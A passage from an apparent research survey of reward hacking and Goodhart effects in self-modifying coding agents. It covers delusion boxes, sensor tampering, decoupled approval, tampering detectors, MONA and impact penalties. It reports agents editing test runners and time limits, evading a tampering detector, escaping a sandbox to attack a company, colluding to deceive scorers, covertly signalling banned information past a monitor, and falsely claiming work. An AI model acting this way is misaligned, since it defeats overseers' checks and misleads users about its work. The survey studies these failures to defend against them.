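In the example with equal normal variances, a random pick from the top 1% has an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the single best of 1,000 candidates. That loss seems modest. A larger difficulty is finding a base policy that is both safe and good enough for its top 1% to be useful. If harm is common under the base policy, limiting it to 100 times the base level gives no protection.

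Self-modification can also weaken the bound. If each new version of the agent becomes the base policy for the next round, the bound grows by a factor of 1/q each time. After five rounds with q = 0.1, it allows harm to be up to 100,000 times as likely as it was at the start. Similarly, a distance penalty limits total drift only if it measures drift from a fixed starting point rather than from the latest version.

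### How much information a safe proxy needs

All these defences limit optimisation. The alternative is to specify the goal well enough that full optimisation is safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information that would take. Their agent knows its environment and perfectly maximises a proxy that its designers fixed in advance and that depends only on outcomes.

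The starting point is that incompetence is fairly safe. A robot with random controls will probably fall over and lie there. A highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold V between the value of these two situations and call anything below it catastrophic. They then prove a lower bound on the number of bits that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

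bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε).

Here ε is slightly above the best expected reward from maximising a proxy unrelated to the goal, and D(V, ε) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. The quantity p is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The factor 1/p arises because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible. Any one safe outcome may be out of reach, so the proxy has to contain something like a long list of alternatives.

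With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. That is a lot to write by hand but not much by machine learning standards. Marklund and colleagues are far more pessimistic about a coding agent, suggesting that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be much less than a full description of one. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or p is far smaller than one in a billion.

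The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad tells us nothing about a blackout a minute longer. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes, with perfect generalisation inside each group and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could remain tiny even then, but their argument assumes that similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Real preferences have much more structure than either theorem allows, and how much information this structure saves is unknown.

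The paper also gives no formula for the level of capability at which a given proxy becomes dangerous. It shows that a fully informed optimiser needs a certain minimum number of bits, and that with any smaller number there is some proxy that, with a limited amount of optimisation, does better than the uninformed starting point. Where the safe range ends for a particular proxy still has to be measured.

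The bound applies only to a fixed proxy, so designers can avoid it by correcting the proxy as they see what the agent does. Gao and colleagues use their 2022 curves to make a rough estimate of the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final true reward rises by βd ln k, assuming that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Fresh models reduce the losses from moving beyond the reward model's training data, but not the overstatement from selecting on a noisy score.

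## What happens when an agent can influence its own sensors?

Designers can lock the coding agent's scoring script and still get meaningless scores if the agent can edit the test runner that writes the log being scored. The agent can then increase the number of logged passes either by making better repairs or by changing the runner to log a pass whatever the result.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an extreme version of this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program it to replace any observation with any other. They considered four types of agent, all idealised learners modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and asked which would use the box.

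A reinforcement-learning agent would use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes and it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent gives probability p to the box's existence and expects an average reward of r if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when p exceeds 1/(2 − r). That threshold is two-thirds if r is 0.5 and about 91% if r is 0.9.

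A goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its goal is a certain pattern of observations. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of reaching the goal halves with each step it takes. If the real goal is ten steps away and the box can fake it in three, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent, which tries to guess its next observation, programs the box to produce monotonous observations.

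The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It can learn little from the output of its own program beyond the fact that the box exists, so it has no reason to use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau argue this only for an agent that already knows its environment, and expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Bill Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the argument also holds only if the box cannot generate truly random observations. Seeking knowledge is also a poor substitute for the goals that designers usually have, since an agent that seeks knowledge about software faults won't necessarily repair them.

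Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Once a reinforcement-learning agent has set the box to report 1 forever, the main threat to its reward is a change to its own program. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its original code. They also say that the Gödel machine's proof requirement would not stop it from using the box, because using the box increases a utility based on observed rewards.

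### Paths from a decision to the reward

Causal influence diagrams let us look for such incentives without assuming an all-powerful agent. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for all other variables. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its observed reward. Influence travels only along the arrows, so influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

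Two paths lead from the coding agent's edits to its score:

edit → repairs → log → score
edit → test runner → log → score

The designers want improvement along the first path, but the second makes sensor tampering a possible instrumental goal. The second path does not show that the agent will tamper, since an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. A missing path is more conclusive, because if the diagram is correct and no edit can affect the test runner, the agent has nothing to gain from trying to tamper with it.

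Everitt and colleagues treat each observation as a function of the state of the world and a parameter that describes how the sensor relates to it. This relationship normally varies somewhat, as when a robot turns its head. Tampering means pushing it outside the range the designers intended. In their example, a robot on a grid sees four squares at a time and earns a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. Visiting a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The robot gets the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, without moving a real one.

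Tampering can also leave an agent with less information if it plans with the same observations that determine its reward. A coding agent that faked its only log would no longer know which repairs had failed. The agent avoids this loss if the reward function has a separate sensor, or if it keeps a true copy of the log for itself.

### Rewards based on histories and beliefs

One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's full history of actions and observations. The history includes the robot's visits to the special square, so the reward function can ignore the diamonds that appear afterwards. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a suitable history-based reward function must exist, because designers can define one that rewards the agent for as long as it follows that policy. In the grid, this function would reward the robot for going one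 step up, one step right and then stopping. Everitt and colleagues also point out that designers who already knew the right policy could more easily program it directly.

A practical history-based reward would have to recognise success however the agent achieves it, so it would need a correct account of how the agent's actions affect its sensors. If the designers forget that the test runner imports a library the agent can edit, the history will contain the edit, but the reward function will still reward the false passes. A history-based reward also gives no protection if the agent replaces the reward function.

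*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes basing reward on the agent's own model of the world instead of directly on its observations. The model predicts future observations and summarises what the agent has inferred so far in a belief state. The reward depends on this belief state, and observations affect it only as evidence. A robot that has just taped a fake diamond to its lens should still believe that the goal area is empty, so it earns nothing.

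In the grid, remembering where the real diamonds are helps the model predict what the robot will see after it tries to add a fifth fake diamond, which removes all the fakes and reveals the true squares again. But training a model only to predict observations doesn't reward it for representing facts that no future observation will reveal. If an edit permanently corrupts the coding agent's only log, the model could predict every line of the log without representing whether the repairs work. A belief-based reward would then be wrong even though the model predicted every observation accurately.

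The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a replacement that represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). After the switch, the old reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may have an instrumental goal to preserve its old model, which is a serious drawback in a system meant to improve itself. They avoid the problem with an agent that plans as if it will always use its current model. This agent has no instrumental goal to influence later models if the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition may fail if the model is a file that other programs can read.

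Hibbard accepts that his method needs an accurate model, but argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding themselves. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This argument is fair for gross errors, which soon become obvious. Smaller errors about whether a task is complete are harder to dismiss, because an agent that searches for plans with a high believed reward tends to find plans that its model overrates.

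### When the observed reward is the only evidence

Both remedies need a way to distinguish true readings from false ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines agents that have only their observed rewards to go on. Its corrupt-reward decision process adds a corruption function, C, to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so that an agent in state s with true reward r observes C(s, r). For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that C is 1 there whatever the true reward. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the environment from the start.

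The paper's no-free-lunch theorem states that if the corruption can take any form, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r instead. The corruption function in the mirror world cancels the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves identically. Its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The robot can't tell whether the shower's high reward is false, or whether it is real and the reward for baking cakes is false.

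Stronger assumptions do not necessarily help. Suppose the designers guarantee that some states have accurate rewards and that at most two of the other n are corrupt. Suppose also that the agent can move freely between states and that high rewards are common. In some environments that meet these conditions, a standard agent's long-run regret is still 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 if n is 100. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence of true ones can do just as badly, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt and so settles in whichever state its prior beliefs favour.

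### Decoupled feedback

An agent that learns a state's reward only while it is in that state can be misled, because its sensor may be faulty there. Decoupled feedback also gives the agent information about states it is not in. Human demonstrations and careful evaluations of past situations can provide this information, and so can stories, which tell people about the value of situations they have never been in.

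For example, suppose there are two states, and the sensor is faulty in at most one of them. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent can check both rewards from each state. If it gets 0 and 1 both times, those must be the true values, because otherwise the sensor would have to be faulty in both states.

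If at most q states have faulty sensors, the agent can determine a reward by observing it from more than 2q states and taking a majority vote. When q is 2, five states are enough, since at least three must give accurate readings. One state is enough if the agent knows its sensors are accurate. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that under these conditions an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and that its average regret can fall to zero.

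The result assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. A supervisor with a consistent prejudice will give the same wrong answer from every viewpoint. For the coding agent, designers could score each candidate with the test runners of five earlier versions and accept the majority result. This would tolerate two faulty runners, but later versions inherit earlier edits, so one bad edit in a common ancestor could corrupt all five.

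*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. Training uses only the supervisor's approval of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose the agent can work, which earns an approval of 1, or press a button, which earns 0 but adds 10 to the feedback it is about to receive. An ordinary agent observes 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. Under decoupled approval, if the agent presses the button with probability p, queries about working receive 1 + 10p on average and queries about the button receive 10p, so feedback for working averages 1 more whatever the value of p.

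Uesato and colleagues prove that when tampering shifts the feedback by the same amount for every query, the expected update is the same as with uncorrupted feedback, even if the supervisor doesn't recognise the tampering. The proof does not cover what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. For example, an edit could make the test runner pass any program that contains that same edit. They suspect that the method can still work if such actions are rare enough, but have not proved it.

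### Tests in REALab

Most simulated environments deliver rewards through a channel that the agent cannot influence. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D world where the agent can influence it. The distance between two blocks represents the current feedback, and the agent can push or throw these blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies all later readings.

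Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval there on a task in which the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

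| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

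The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain by disturbing the blocks, but still did so in 6% of episodes. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. Most of the reduction from 78% to 6% came from using approval. An approval agent maximises only the next judgement, so it threw blocks it happened to come across but did not seek them out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

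The figures are averages over only two training runs. The approval scores came from a network that the researchers trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test whether people could supply approval of that quality. Decoupling may make a human supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to judge actions that the agent does not take.

In an earlier test on a separate standard agent, the tampering detector caught every episode with tampering. The agent that trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

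### Detecting false measurements

Detectors may do better if they can use a model's internal representation of the situation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets to test this idea. In the simplest, a short Python program places a diamond in a vault, and further code may then remove it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. Sometimes all three still indicate a diamond after it is gone, for example because the code has left an equally hard rock and overwritten the other two checks. The other datasets contain stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, texts with artificial modifications, and functions that may pass their tests without being correct.

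The detectors could learn from easy examples known to be free of tampering and from harder ones that had measurements but no labels for the true outcome. Roger and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, here the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

One technique uses failed tampering to help detect successful tampering. If the three checks disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The technique trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise these cases, in the hope that it will also detect interference that corrupts all three. It was the best method on the stories and beat the simple baselines on the modified texts, but fell well short of a classifier trained on the true answers. Several methods also beat the baselines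 on the vault. On the functions, which were closest to real software work, the simple baselines did better than the specialised methods.

No model in these early tests had learned to tamper, and the researchers constructed the false measurements themselves. The incorrect functions also resemble the fake squaring function more than a tampered log, since the tests run properly and just miss the error. A critic on the forum LessWrong, responding to *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, found the line between measurement tampering and ordinary specification gaming "too slippery" and doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks.

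Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, attempted a related task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They then tested whether detectors given labelled examples only of normal answers to easy questions could flag the faulty rule on hard ones. One detector, which could also use unlabelled test data, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama. No detector worked well for every model and task. Detection had been easier in an earlier version with only two names, probably because the detectors could detect the names themselves.

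Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 makes many errors when tampering is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 passes are false, and that the detector's scores for true and false passes follow normal distributions with equal variance. A threshold that flags 5% of the true passes would catch about 71 of the false ones, but it would also flag 495 true ones. At the same 5% rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 would catch only about 31 false passes.

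Research in late 2026 has returned to what happens when a monitor's verdicts become part of training, the problem that defeated the REALab detector. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trains models against probes and language-model judges in environments with a loophole. The probes are trained on data from outside those environments, and the judges are given a description that omits the loophole. The paper also tests simulated monitors that are right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time and whose errors are random. Random errors are relatively harmless, since a monitor that is right 70% of the time still penalises hacking more than twice as often as honest work, whereas the REALab agent did its damage by finding a consistent blind spot.

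*hacktrace* (2026) labels attempted shortcuts in code generation separately from successful ones, so that researchers can compare monitors trained on each. Like the 2023 probe, it uses failures, which can be evidence of what an agent may do later. The paper also cites earlier studies that question whether a probe trained on one policy still works as the agent changes. This is a particular concern for self-modifying agents, which change with every edit they keep.

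Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, rather than to train it. An acceptance gate could use a detector in the same way, but the protection would weaken as the agent proposed more tampered edits. If the detector has a 90% chance of catching each tampered edit, independently of the others, and the agent proposes twenty of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

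## How does a proxy distort what an agent does with its actions and tools?

The coding agent can earn undeserved passes even if the test runner logs every result correctly and the script counts them correctly. The score rewards any action that raises the number of passes, whether it repairs the program or leaves it broken.

### Two routes to a higher score

Causal Goodhart, where someone intervenes on a proxy that doesn't cause the goal, gives a way to tell these actions apart. An action can reach the score by two routes:

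action → goal → proxy
action → proxy

Suppose an agent needs an hour to repair a program but only ten minutes to write a special case, which recognises a test's input and returns the expected output. In ten hours, it can get 10 passes by repairing programs or 60 by writing special cases. If every earlier agent made only repairs, the records will show a perfect match between passing programs and correct ones, but that match depended on those agents not writing special cases. Designers can tell repairs from special cases by asking whether the action would still raise the score if the program stayed broken, as a special case would.

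A proxy often distorts an agent's actions because designers score a command instead of its effect. Suppose the harness awards a point each time the agent issues a command to restart a failed server. The log of commands is accurate, but the agent earns the point even if the server stays down, and it can earn ten points by issuing the command ten times.

An agent's report on its own work is also a poor proxy for the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of files and compared their final reports with the transcripts. The agents left some files unopened in two-thirds of runs. In about four out of five of those, they did not tell the user, and they often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such false claims as in runs where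 they opened every file. An evaluator that scored the reports would have mistaken most of the incomplete reviews for complete ones. Counting the files opened would be better, though an agent can open a file without examining it.

Simulators give agents another way to exploit a proxy. In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures by selecting those that moved fastest. On land, a creature could reach a high speed by falling over. Others gained free energy from errors in the simulated physics, even rounding errors. The simulator measured their speed correctly in both cases, but the remedies differ. Falling over also works in the real world, so the designers have to change the reward to prevent it, whereas the free energy exists only in the simulator, so they have to fix the physics. A coding agent's practice environment can have flaws like these physics errors. For example,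 a program might run quickly there only because the answers are already cached.

### Changed running conditions

A software agent can also change the conditions it works under. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024, wrote and ran its own machine-learning experiments. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making them run faster.

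In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their offline sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

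A longer time limit is harder to classify than a special case, because the extra passes may be genuine. Suppose the incumbent passes 50 of the 100 practice tasks with ten minutes for each. The candidate passes 58, but one of its edits raised the limit to an hour. Even if all 58 repairs are correct, the comparison no longer shows that the candidate is the better agent, because the incumbent might also have passed 58 with an hour per task. Users may also pay for up to six times as much computing. The acceptance gate needs to give both versions the same budget, set in code that neither can edit.

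### Gaming or an ambiguous instruction?

It is not always clear whether an agent knows a shortcut is forbidden. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) examined this by repeating an earlier chess experiment on GPT-6 Astra. The prompt said the model was being evaluated on its "ability to play chess" against a best-in-class algorithm. The model had to play one game as White through a small script, and only a win scored. The strong chess engine Stockfish was available on the machine, and the prompt neither mentioned nor forbade it. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts, won 19 games and drew one, and never disclosed this use in its final output.

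Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. In all five new attempts, the model read the file at the start, never used the engine and lost. This sample is so small that a model that used the engine in 45% of games would still avoid it in all five about one time in twenty.

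A larger search supports the result. Hoang tried 41 wordings three times each, then gave the five most promising ones ten fresh runs so that lucky results in the first round would not affect the final rates. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten. Defining the term as "Your own knowledge" left it at three in ten.

Hoang concludes that the original prompt was ambiguous, and that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. The size of the change makes this plausible. The model's failure to mention the engine is weak evidence against it, since an agent may not mention a tool it thinks is allowed. Brendan Long replied that a user needs to know before asking that the AI will do what the user intends. Hoang could test dozens of wordings because the shortcut was already known, but a designer who hasn't thought of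 the engine has no reason to rule it out. Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) tests for this problem by planting detectable shortcuts in coding tasks and varying how much the prompt reveals about them.

Ambiguity cannot explain every case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that falls outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, some models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. One model, given a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible, wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. But when AISI asked models about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, which may have been a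 genuine misunderstanding. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a similar finding that 72% of hacking episodes in one benchmark included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

Hoang's 19 wins are an example of Goodhart's law whether the model misread the task or ignored the rules, because either way they measured Stockfish's ability. The distinction matters for the remedy, since a clearer instruction helps an agent that misread the task but not one that ignores the rules.

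### How often current models cheat

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant is repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

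| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), so the order of the leading models means little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

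The rates also depend heavily on the test. In AISI's cybersecurity tests earlier in the year, the share of runs in which a model attempted to cheat ranged from 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. It found no clear trend between cheating and capability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%.

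A low cheating rate may also be partly due to a model recognising that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. peralice calls these results very tentative, and the one-line experiment used a single environment.

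These tests mostly start each agent afresh, whereas a self-modifying agent may see what earlier versions did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of exposure in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated with an empty shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. On new problems with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A self-improving system that keeps rejected candidates for later versions to study could therefore spread the shortcuts that its gate has caught.

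### Optimising one step at a time

Some shortcuts need several steps, with an early action preparing the ground for a later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for such plans, even if nobody can recognise them. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the reward now plus the discounted rewards to come:

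r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA counts only the current step, but adds an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later:

immediate reward + approval.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to help.

Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Simple and thorough tests are both correct, so either kind earns a reward of 0.9. The code then passes all of the simple tests, for a reward of 1, but only 60% of the thorough ones, for a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training reinforces simple tests if later rewards count in full, because the total reward is 1.9 with simple tests and 1.5 with thorough ones. Under MONA, the later reward has no effect on the first step, so the two kinds tie at 0.9. An overseer who foresees that thorough tests lead to better code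 can break the tie.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, and code that passed them but failed higher-quality held-out tests. MONA earned less observed reward but did better on the held-out tests. Both methods used the same evaluator, which ignored how much the tests covered, so MONA's advantage came from removing the incentive to write easy tests, without any extra supervision.

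In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

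In the third experiment, an agent on a grid was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can get almost twice the reward by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

A theorem about the corresponding causal diagram explains the pattern. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control the states and rewards of every later step, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent may still try to mislead the overseer about the current action, and MONA doesn't prevent single-step shortcuts, such as hard-coding the tests' expected outputs.

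The protection also fails if outcomes leak into the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. This is a serious limitation for self-modifying agents, because an acceptance gate that keeps edits according to later test scores selects on outcomes over many steps, even if MONA trained the model that proposed the edits.

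MONA also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. Performance also suffers when the overseer forecasts poorly. In the grid, as the researchers added more noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to perform well. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, since the harm from a bad strategy was still limited.

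### Charging for changes in ability

Attainable utility preservation takes a different approach. It lets the agent plan ahead but charges it for changing its ability to reach other goals. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals and a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out the method, the agent maximises

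R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where PENALTY(s, a) is the sum over all auxiliary goals of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|. R is the possibly faulty main reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all rewards are positive, SCALE can be the sum of the baseline values Qᵢ(s, a₀).

Suppose the agent with the full build cache has two auxiliary goals, building the other team's program and storing new files. If it does nothing, each goal has a value of 10. Deleting the other team's file changes the values to 4 and 12, so the penalty is 6 + 2 = 8. With a scale of 20 and λ = 2, the scaled penalty is 2 × 8/20 = 0.8, so the deletion isn't worthwhile if freeing the space earns a reward of 0.5. Deleting the agent's own temporary files might change the values only to 10 and 11, for a scaled penalty of 0.1.

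This agent didn't need to be told which files mattered, because one of its auxiliary goals happened to depend on the right one. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that in small gridworlds, agents with randomly chosen auxiliary goals still earned their main reward while avoiding side effects. They also compared favourably with an agent penalised only for losing access to other states. A real file system is much harder, since random goals could easily miss the one file that matters. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a penalty preserves an agent's ability to make electric cars but not every other latent ability its owners may want, and suggests covering a large set of goals instead.

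A penalty on changes in an agent's abilities can fail if the agent builds a helper. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2020 that an agent could build a second agent to pursue the main reward without limit, while restraining its maker just enough to keep the maker's abilities at their baseline values. The penalty would stay near zero however much the helper changed the world, because it measures only what the original agent can do. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* gives a more optimistic view of penalties that preserve flexibility. It predicts that, where resources are limited and the future is uncertain, they will lead an agent to build only helpers that it can easily stop or redirect. Armstrong's helper is a deliberate exception to that pattern, so the risk depends on whether a capable agent would find it.

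The penalty also conflicts directly with self-improvement. A better routine for searching files raises the coding agent's ability to reach almost any goal, and the penalty applies to increases in this ability as well as decreases. Penalising only decreases would allow the new routine, but it would also allow the agent to give itself a longer time limit, more memory and wider permissions.

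## When does an agent gain by changing its own evaluator?

An agent can raise its score without tampering with its sensors or cheating on its task, by rewriting the script that computes the score. The coding agent could do this by adding two lines that fix its saved accuracy at 1.0. It has a reason to add them if it judges the edit with the new script, which would give it a perfect score, but not if it uses the old script, because its repairs would score no better than before.

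### A gridworld with a changeable reward function

Everitt and colleagues study this choice in a small gridworld, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, θ_diamond and θ_rock, define the reward function, and the reward at each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the right values are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with these reversed. If it steps on the user's square, the user corrects both values. Each value also has its own square, which flips it between 1 and −1 when the agent steps there. The designers expect the agent to pass the user on its way to the goal area and to stay off the other two squares.

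Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and count only the reward per step once a plan is complete.

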